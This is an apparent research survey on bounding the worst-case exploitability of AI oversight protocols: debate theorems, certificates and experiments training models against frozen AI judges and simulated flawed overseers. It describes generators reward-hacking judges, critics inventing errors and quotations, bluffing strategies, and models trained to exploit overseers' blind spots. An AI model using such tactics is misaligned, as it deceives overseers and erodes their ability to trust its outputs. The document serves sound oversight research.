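The largest loss the rules allow is always an upper bound. For the coin-tossing overseer in the two-channel game, this bound is 2, which is twice the true worst-case loss. The methods below give tighter bounds.

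### An opponent that sees the inspector's draw

The coin-tossing overseer inspects channel A or B with equal probability, and undetected harm causes a loss of 1 on A and 2 on B. An opponent that could see the result of the toss would always use the uninspected channel, for an average gain of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. This opponent could also ignore the toss and copy any strategy of the real AI system, so the real system cannot gain more than 1.5. Testing only channel A gave a lower bound of 0.5, so the worst-case loss is between 0.5 and 1.5.

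The upper bound is loose because seeing the toss gives the opponent a large advantage. The tester can correct for this by penalizing the opponent for its luck. The penalty for each channel is the difference between that channel's actual and average loss.

| Overseer inspects | Harm on | Loss | Average loss on that channel | Charge | Loss minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
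| B | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

After the charge, harm on A is worth 0.5 and harm on B is worth 1, whatever the result of the toss. The opponent no longer gains from seeing the result, and the bound falls to exactly 1.

The bound is still valid because the positive and negative penalties cancel on average for an opponent that cannot see the toss. That opponent's average gain therefore stays the same, and the informed opponent can still copy its strategy.

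The tester does not need to know the exact losses, as long as the charges average zero for an opponent without the extra information. If the tester thought both losses were half their real size, the charges would be half as large and the bound would be 1.125.

Without charges, the bound can be useless when the opponent has many options. In the earlier audit example, an AI system completed 1,000 sessions a day and the overseer missed careful harm 76% of the time. An opponent that saw all the monitor's labels and the reviewers' draws in advance could almost always pick a session that nobody would review, so the bound would be nearly 100%. The ideal charge lowers it to 76%.

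### The general method

*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) developed this approach for sequences of decisions under uncertainty, such as when to buy and sell stored natural gas. In many such problems, a company can simulate a plan but cannot compute the best one. The opponent faces the same kind of problem once the overseer's strategy is fixed.

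The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw all the chance outcomes of one run in advance, including the overseer's random choices.
2. Show them to the opponent and find the sequence of actions with the highest total payoff after charges. Nothing is uncertain any more, so this is an ordinary optimisation problem.
3. Repeat this for many draws and average the results.

Let s_t be what the real opponent would know at step t, a_t its action and r_t its payoff. Let V̂ be an estimate of how much it can still gain from a given point onwards. The charge at step t is

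$$z_t = \big[r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) \,\big|\, s_t, a_t\big]$$

and the best response's average winnings b satisfy

$$b \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a_0,a_1,\dots} \sum_t (r_t - z_t)\Big]$$

The inequality holds for any estimate V̂, and it becomes an equality if V̂ is exactly what a best response would gain. However, anyone who knew that function would not need a bound (Brown and Smith, 2022), so in practice people use approximations. Better approximations usually give tighter bounds. The tester can also tighten the bound by showing the opponent only some of the future, but this makes the optimisation harder.

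A trained exploiter often comes with a suitable V̂, because many learning algorithms estimate future payoffs. In *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, El Shar and Jiang (2020) use a learner's current estimates to set the charges and compute upper and lower bounds from the same simulated runs. They then move any estimate that falls outside the bounds back inside. They prove that the bounds remain valid on average even if the expectation in the charge is estimated from a random sample. A tester could use an exploiter's winnings for a lower bound and its value estimates for an upper bound. The gap between them would limit how much the exploiter could have missed.

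When the overseer has private information, s_t must include the probabilities the opponent assigns to what it cannot see. *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli, 2019) extends the method to decision problems of this kind.

### Two games with known answers

In *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, Haugh and Wang (2014) tried the method on two games small enough to solve exactly. In the first, two players choose simultaneously in each of two rounds, and one pays the other. The game value is 5. Haugh and Wang gave the paying player a slightly wrong strategy, against which a best response wins 5.6, so its exploitability is 0.6. They set the charges using rough estimates of the second round's value, 8 and −8 instead of the correct 10 and −10. From 10,000 simulated draws, they estimated an upper bound of 5.82 on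 the best response's winnings, with a standard error of 0.02. With the correct values, the bound was exactly 5.6.

The second game is closer to oversight. A manufacturer illegally dumps waste every night at one of ten sites along a line, and an inspector visits one site a night. If they choose the same site, the inspector detects the dumping with a probability between 50% and 95%. The probability is higher the closer each stays to the site it chose the night before. Two detections in a row put the manufacturer out of business. The manufacturer wants to stay in business as long as possible, and the inspector wants the opposite.

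Haugh and Wang started with both players choosing sites uniformly at random. Fixing the inspector's strategy gave an upper bound of 365.5 nights on how long the manufacturer could survive. Fixing the manufacturer's strategy gave a lower bound of 128.8 nights on how soon any inspector could shut it down. The game value lies between these bounds, so the inspector's exploitability was at most 365.5 − 128.8 = 236.7 nights.

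They then improved both strategies step by step and recalculated the bounds. After only two rounds, the bounds were very tight. The new strategies were closer to optimal and also gave better estimates for the charges. A wide gap between the bounds can therefore mean that the strategies are exploitable, that the charges are poor, or both.

### Where the optimisation is still too hard

The result is an upper bound only if the tester finds the true maximum in step 2, or a number above it. A search that finds only a fairly good sequence of actions would reintroduce the original problem.

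The method has limited use for debates. Showing a debater the judge's random choices in advance removes uncertainty, but the debater could still write far too many different texts to check. The method is better suited to audits and monitors where the AI system has only a few options and the difficulty comes from random draws and hidden information.

### Certificates from part of a game

Testers can also bound exploitability without exploring the whole game if they know limits on the payoffs in the unexplored part. Suppose the AI system in the two-channel game has a third option, C, that nobody has examined, but the overseer knows it can never cause a loss above 0.6. An overseer who inspects A a third of the time loses 2/3 on average, whether the harm is on A or B. C can't cause a larger loss than that, so the worst-case loss is still 2/3. The AI system can force an average loss of 2/3 using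 only A and B, whatever the overseer does. The overseer's exploitability is therefore zero, and the tester does not need to examine C.

If C could cause a loss of up to 0.9, the worst-case loss would be at most 0.9 and exploitability at most 0.9 − 2/3 ≈ 0.23. The tester could then accept that figure or examine C to try to lower it.

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, turned this idea into a general method. They explore part of a game and replace each unexplored branch with a single ending that has a lowest and a highest possible payoff. Write α(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when every unexplored branch gives its lowest payoff, and β(x, y) when every one gives its highest. For a pair of strategies x and y, they calculate

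$$\varepsilon = \max_{x'} \beta(x',y) - \min_{y'} \alpha(x,y')$$

The first term is the most that anyone could win against y, and the second is the least that x could earn. NashConv and each player's exploitability in the full game are at most ε, whatever the players do in the unexplored part. Zhang and Sandholm call the explored part together with the two strategies a certificate. The time needed to check a certificate grows with its size, not with the size of the game.

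To find a certificate, they start with only the first decision and solve the explored part twice, once with the lowest payoffs and once with the highest. This gives each player a pessimistic strategy, which assumes the worst about unexplored branches, and an optimistic one, which assumes the best. They then explore the branches that two optimistic players would reach and solve again. When optimistic play no longer reaches any unexplored branch, the pessimistic strategies are an exact equilibrium of the full game.

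The table shows the sizes of their certificates, all with ε = 0, as a share of the positions in the full game. In Goofspiel, players bid for a series of prizes and can use each bid only once. In the version with open bids, one player sees the other's bid before choosing.

| Game | Positions in full game | Certificate found | After removing unneeded parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search game | 234,705 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
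| Goofspiel, open bids, 4 prizes | 2,229 | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Goofspiel, open bids, 6 prizes | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids, 4 prizes | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids, 6 prizes | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids, random order, 5 prizes | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 5 card ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Leduc poker, 13 card ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

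The shares fell as the games grew, but much more slowly when players hid their bids. The Leduc games allowed unlimited raises and were therefore infinite, so Zhang and Sandholm counted only positions with up to 12 raises in a row. Their algorithm solved the infinite game exactly without searching beyond that point.

### Games without small certificates

A game with no hidden information or chance events and N possible endings can have a certificate of roughly √N positions, under some assumptions about the game's shape. For a game with a trillion endings, that is about a million positions. Games in which each player makes a single hidden choice have certificates of a similar size, if a small error is acceptable.

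Other games have no small certificates, even approximate ones. Zhang and Sandholm's example is repeated matching pennies. In each round, both players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match. The second player then learns the first player's choice, but the first learns nothing. Zhang and Sandholm prove that if the game has N positions, a certificate with error ε needs at least about N^(1−cε) of them for some constant c, which is nearly the whole game when ε is small.

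An overseer who decides at random whether to audit each task in a long series is in a similar position. But a game without a small certificate may still have a simple proof. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin every round wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so that strategy is unexploitable.

Small certificates can also be hard to find. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a certificate within a constant factor of the smallest one's size, even when given the whole game. If the algorithm can only explore the game step by step, the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest certificate.

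The 2020 method also assumes that the tester can jump to any point in the game and knows the probabilities of chance events. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, drop both assumptions. Their algorithms only play the game from the start, and they widen the payoff limits where they have few samples of a chance event. After t plays, the limits are correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t². The guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes about four times as many plays. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In small versions of Goofspiel and Leduc poker, they obtained informative certificates, meaning only that the guaranteed error was below the full range of payoffs, after fewer plays than the game had positions.

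For an AI judge, the main obstacle is finding useful limits for the unexplored part. The only obvious limit on an untried argument is that the judge accepts it with probability at most 100%. Certificates are more promising where something outside the judge caps the damage. For example, if an AI agent can spend at most $100 and has no way around that cap, no untested spending plan can lose more than $100.

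Zhang and Sandholm also choose the strategies as they build the certificate, whereas a tester usually starts with a protocol that someone else designed. They leave open how to find the smallest certificate for a given pair of strategies.

### Prover-estimator debate as a bound

A proof about a debate's rules can cover every possible argument. In prover-estimator debate, where an estimator gives probabilities for a prover's subclaims, the guarantee depends on how sensitive the prover's argument is to mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

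In the earlier example of a majority vote among papers, two thirds of which support the claim, ρ = 4. If an argument needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, then ρ = 100, because if each subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong every time. Long mathematical proofs are therefore unstable in this sense, while conclusions drawn from many separate pieces of evidence may be stable.

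Suppose a debate has d levels, and let p be the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the prover's average payoff:

- An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable.
- For every prover, some estimator holds its average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be as small as desired if the estimator has enough computing power.

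The first result holds because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level. An estimator that gives a false probability early on must either contradict itself later or face human judgement at the end, and either way it loses more than it gained.

The second result turns a payoff into a bound on the error rate. If a prover earns u on average against such an estimator, then

$$p \;\ge\; \rho^{\,d+1}(u-\eta)$$

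With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If a prover earns 0.0038 and η is 0.00004, it must answer at least 96% of questions correctly. A prover that ignores its payoff can still give wrong answers, but its average payoff will be low enough to reveal this.

At an equilibrium in which the estimator responds to the prover, the guaranteed accuracy is more than 1 − 5ε, so guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires ε = 0.01. Even in a debate of only three levels, training would then have to be extremely precise, because the players must be within 0.01/256 ≈ 0.00004 of equilibrium on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1.

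A lack of stable arguments makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because stability matters only for the honest prover. If the only available arguments are unstable, a prover with the right answer may lose, but a prover with the wrong answer still cannot gain much on average.

### What the proof assumes about the estimator

The second result shows that a good enough estimator exists for each prover, but it does not show that the overseer has one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this by improving an estimator step by step, but each step requires the correct answers, so nobody can run the procedure in practice. Their bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. A smaller estimator may work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

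The theorem bounds the error rate when the critic responds well to this particular speaker. A frozen estimator could be much more exploitable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover to keep it close to a best response.

The guarantee is an average over a known distribution of questions, so it no longer applies if users ask different questions after deployment or an attacker picks the questions.

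Proofs can contain mistakes too. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong instead.

### A bound that holds for every question

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the critic a fixed rule for choosing a subclaim. The critic gives each subclaim a weight, choosing the weights with the smallest total such that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. If the total weight of all subclaims is more than ρ, the argument is too sensitive and the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

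Suppose the first debater's conclusion is false. Its false answers to the subclaims must be enough to reverse the conclusion, so together they have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. The critic therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate then continues on that false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, a person judges a single remaining claim, so

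$$\Pr(\text{first debater loses}) \;\ge\; \rho^{-d}$$

The critic only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. It follows the same rule whatever the first debater does, so honest play is a dominant strategy on each question. The overseer can therefore program the critic's rule instead of hoping that training will produce it, which makes the theorem a direct bound on the worst case of a fixed protocol.

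With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a debater with a wrong answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. Suppose the overseer runs 293 debates and accepts the answer only if the debater wins all of them. The overseer then accepts a wrong answer with probability at most (63/64)^293, or about 1%. If accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the protocol's exploitability on that question is at most 0.01. Checking every lowest-level claim in an argument with 99 subclaims at each step would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements.

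The number of debates grows quickly with depth. With ten levels, ρ^d is about a million, and the same 1% bound takes nearly 5 million debates. A better protocol could not avoid this growth without further assumptions. The paper proves that if each step has sensitivity at least ρ and the lowest-level claims are all different, a checker that is correct with probability at least 1 − ε must ask for at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements. With three levels and ρ = 4, 95% accuracy takes at least 58 judgements. The lower bound applies only when the checker learns about human judgement solely by asking questions, as all earlier theoretical work on debate has assumed.

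### When the judge makes mistakes

Even rare exceptions to the assumption that human judgement is always correct on the lowest-level claims can have a large effect. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at random, an honest debater would win all 293 debates with probability 0.99^293, or only about 5%, so the rule above would reject most correct answers.

The overseer could allow some losses instead. But if the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, a debater with a wrong answer may lose only about 2.5% of debates, compared with 1% for an honest one. Telling them apart reliably would take many more debates. If the judge's error rate were well above 1/64, the difference would be even harder to detect.

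Errors that the debater can predict are worse. If a debater knows that the judge always accepts a certain type of false claim, it could try to build an argument whose only false lowest-level claims are of that type. If it succeeded, it would never lose, however often the overseer repeated the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

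The rule for combining subclaims also has to be right. If most papers in a field make the same mistake, a debate can correctly establish that the majority supports a false claim. The overseer has to choose this rule before the debate, and neither theorem provides a way to check it.

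## Experiments on AI judges, debates and simulated overseers

Useful upper bounds are hard to obtain for AI judges, so researchers mostly test them with models they prompted or trained. In most of these experiments, the model earns reward when the judge approves its answer. Training then approximates a best response to the judge's score, but that response is not always the strategy that harms the overseer most.

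### Pleasing the judge and harming the overseer

For an answer x, let s(x) be the probability that the judge approves it, and let c(x) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model trained to please the judge and a model that does the overseer the most harm maximise different averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[s(x)\,(1-c(x))\big]$$

Suppose a model can either work carefully or bluff. When it works carefully, it answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. When it bluffs, it answers half the questions correctly, and the judge approves 75% of correct and wrong answers alike.

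| Strategy | Approved | Approved and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 78% | 6% |
| Bluffing | 75% | 37.5% |

A model trained for approval will work carefully, and a tester will measure an error rate of 6%. A model trained to be approved while wrong would bluff and raise the error rate to 37.5%. The 6% is therefore a valid but very loose lower bound on the worst-case error rate.

By the same reasoning, a bad result is stronger evidence when the model was trained only for approval. If such a model gives many wrong answers that the judge approves, the judge must be easy to exploit, because nobody rewarded the model for being wrong.

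### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to win a judge's approval. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new generation of models might overtake the older one supervising its training.

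The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Kenton and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the generator:

- Single player: the judge reads the generator's solution and votes on whether the final answer is correct.
- Debate: the judge also reads a critique before voting, and the critic earns reward for votes against the generator.
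- Verified reward: a program compares the final answer with the correct one. This gives a rough ceiling for the other two.

Training under the first two conditions did not use the correct answers. The table shows the generator's highest accuracy on the validation problems.

| Condition | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Verified reward | 77.3% | 1 |

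Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the single-player condition and the ceiling, though this figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really the higher one, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

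The two conditions differed more after accuracy peaked. In the single-player condition, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In debate, accuracy took longer to peak and then stayed near that level. An overseer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so in practice they could not have stopped the single-player training at 72.6%.

### The judge's agreement with the truth

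Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let t be the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves. If p is the share of all answers that are correct, and q the share of all answers that the judge approves, then

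$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves 70 of the correct answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones is right 85% of the time and has an MCC of 0.58. If the generator then learns to be more persuasive, the judge might approve 74 of the correct answers and 23 of the wrong ones. It would still be right 76% of the time, but its MCC would fall to 0.17 because it would approve almost everything.

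In the single-player condition, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator learned to win votes in ways unrelated to the mathematics, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Some of that difference may be due to slower learning. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues made each update a quarter of the size, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. So after the same number of steps, the debate generator had trained less against the judge. Slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak, though a gentler training schedule might have contributed to that too.

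The researchers also checked whether the two players were still improving by matching each against versions of the other from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training and the critic after about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. This does not show that either had found a best response, because both may have been stuck. In the Go experiments, newly trained exploiters beat programs that earlier exploiters had failed to beat. The equivalent test here would be to freeze the final critic along with the judge and train a new generator against both.

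The generator earned much more on its training problems than on new ones under the verified reward, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, an exploiter that learns to fool a judge on a few hundred questions will probably fool it on others.

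### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic helps the judge by winning when the generator is wrong, but when the generator is right, the critic can win only by making the judge reject a correct answer. Training on those questions therefore rewards the critic for causing the error that oversight is meant to prevent.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. A generator that loses whatever it writes gets no useful signal about which answers are correct. Limits of at most 150 words prevented this, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that ordinary solutions contained catastrophic errors. Kenton and colleagues now expect a critic to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

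A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. The results were also stable only in the game with this limit, and the same judge was highly exploitable without it.

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard everything except the generator's first answer once training ends. They want a generator that solves problems correctly, and a harsh critic may help produce one. An overseer who also wants to rely on the judge's verdicts, for example to decide which answers to act on, would have to care about false criticism too.

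A separate experiment suggests the judge may limit how much an honest critic could help. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They think the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard for the critic to change.

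### A weaker judge and an extra round

To test how the results depend on the judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words. In the single-player condition, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than before. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further, with accuracy following the same order.

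With both a critique and a reply, the weakened judge trained a generator almost as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. With the standard judge, adding the reply gave no advantage.

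The extra round did not make the players more honest. The critic often invented errors or quotations, and the generator answered with emphatic and accusatory language. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides.

### Instructions to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weakened judge, told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. Accuracy started much lower than with ordinary instructions but recovered during training to about the same peak. The generator learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem won votes more easily than defending a wrong answer.

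This experiment rewarded the generator only for approval, so it did not test the overseer's worst case. It shows that training can override a misleading instruction. Rewarding the generator for being wrong would give it an incentive to keep looking for wrong answers that the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild stress test.

With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training because its reward favoured doing so. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, but the generator's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

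### Why related studies reached different results

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project in which another team trained a generator and a critic on competition mathematics to win the approval of a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. In the version with more turns, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final message.

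A generator can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge starts rejecting nearly everything, approving only 10% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are then a poor guide to which answers to trust, but a correct answer is still ten times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct answers.

The problems in that project were also easier. The model had nearly mastered them before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited how much it could write, including its reasoning. They call this a key difference, and it may explain some of the disagreement. The critic's freedom may explain more, because the critic could write several times the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed and, in the longer version, spoke last. Both projects found that an unrestrained critic exploits the judge.

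A second project that they discuss used best-of-N selection in place of training. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, formal-proof and visual-puzzle problems, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. They then calculated what would happen if each player drew n texts at random from its pool and kept the one that the judge scored best. If a text ranks i-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that the player ends up with it is

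$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

The first term is the chance that no drawn text ranks higher, and the second is the chance that every drawn text ranks lower. With N = 50, a player has a 2% chance of using the best text after drawing one, and about an 18% chance after drawing ten.

Without a critic, selecting solutions for approval made them less accurate on the programming and formal-proof problems, though more accurate on the puzzles. Adding an ordinary critique largely fixed the loss of accuracy, and selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator.

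These findings are compatible if a frozen critic works only until the generator adapts to it. Best-of-N selection can choose only from texts that the original model produces fairly often. In a long training run, the generator can learn arguments that were once extremely rare, including ones that a frozen critic fails to answer. The best-of-N results are also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

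### Debate without training

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prompted one model to solve a problem and argue for its solution, a second copy to agree or disagree, and a weaker model to judge. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the first model's output. Because they did not optimise the players, their experiment shows how the judge performs against debaters that have not been adapted to it. It does not measure a best response to the judge's score or the overseer's worst case.

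The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores low. The last two columns of the table show how many of the judge's correct verdicts involved its own checking, as a share of all its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
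|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two differences could easily be due to chance.

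Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the other two, where the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion rather than test it. Because there were only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, the data cannot show whether each one matters separately. The three successful pairings were also the most capable.

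Accepting the critic's verdict did the judge little harm here because the critics were free to agree and seldom invented objections. When they erred, they mostly approved wrong answers. After training like that of Kenton and colleagues, a critic would object to nearly everything, and the same judge would probably do much worse. A developer who tested the judge only with prompted critics would miss this weakness.

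The critics' behaviour may also explain why studies disagree about extra rounds. Elasky and colleagues found that further exchanges added nothing. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped when a trained critic was misleading a weak judge. A reply is most useful when there is a false accusation to answer, and prompted critics made few false accusations.

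The choice of baseline also affects how useful debate appears. In many earlier experiments, researchers assigned consultants a side, so some had to defend answers they would not have given. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant argue for its own answer, which makes consultancy a stronger baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments also compared the protocols incorrectly, because the judge's accuracy reflects the advantage of honesty over lying in debate but not in consultancy.

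### Training a prover and an estimator

The theorems about prover-estimator debate describe players close to a best response but do not guarantee that ordinary training will produce such players. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train both players from start to finish.

The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the two players worked down through its subclaims, following the protocol. Larger language models replaced the human judge at the end, checking the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

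Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round to reduce its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

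Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%.

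Guan and Hou argue that the cause was not simply a lack of scale. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. They find that each of the theory's assumptions failed in practice: the estimator was poorly calibrated, the arguments were incoherent, the players did not respond well to each other, and the final checks were noisy. These failures reinforced one another. Vague subclaims were hard to check, noisy checks gave the estimator little to learn from, and an estimator that was close to guessing gave the prover no consistent errors to exploit.

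This is a plausible account of how training broke down, but it does not rule out scale as the reason. A more capable model might write coherent subclaims from the start, which would make the checks more reliable and give both players something to learn from. Even the largest of the three models was small, and its training took four days for 120 rounds. The smallest model's run lasted 100 rounds with an update every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates, probably too few to change its behaviour much. Guan and Hou list model size and computing power first among the study's limitations.

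Guan and Hou also describe the players as settling on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. The measurements fit the second description better. The prover hardly changed and earned negative rewards, so it had not learned to exploit anything. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about how exploitable the estimator was, or about prover-estimator debate between competent players. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then training it together with the prover. Freezing the estimator after the first stage and training a prover against it would give a direct lower bound on how exploitable it is.

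### Overseers with known flaws

The Codenames experiment introduced earlier, from *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025), does reward a model for winning approval when it is wrong. The model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, gives a clue for a board of six good words and four bad ones. A fixed program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue until it reaches a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

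The researchers simulated three kinds of flawed overseer. A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, so it sometimes underrates a clue. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, so it sometimes overrates a clue. A biased overseer looks at every word but halves the clue's similarity to two of the bad words, which also leads it to overrate clues.

The researchers combined these overseers with three protocols. In the basic protocol, the overseer estimates the score by itself. In consultancy, the model lists the words it is aiming at, and the overseer checks only whether the guesser will reach them all before a bad word. In the critique protocol, a second model claims that a specific bad word will come before one of the listed words, and the overseer checks only that claim.

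Each model was trained either on the overseer's score alone or with the adversarial incentive described earlier, which rewards a gap between the scores of the flawed overseer and a flawless one. The table compares incentives of 0 and 0.75 over 4,096 new games. The overseer's scores are on a different scale outside the basic protocol, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score, 0 | True score, 0.75 | Overseer's score, 0 | Overseer's score, 0.75 |
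|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Basic | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| Basic | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Basic | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 4.26 | 3.94 |
| Consultancy | Flawless or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| Critique | Flawless, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
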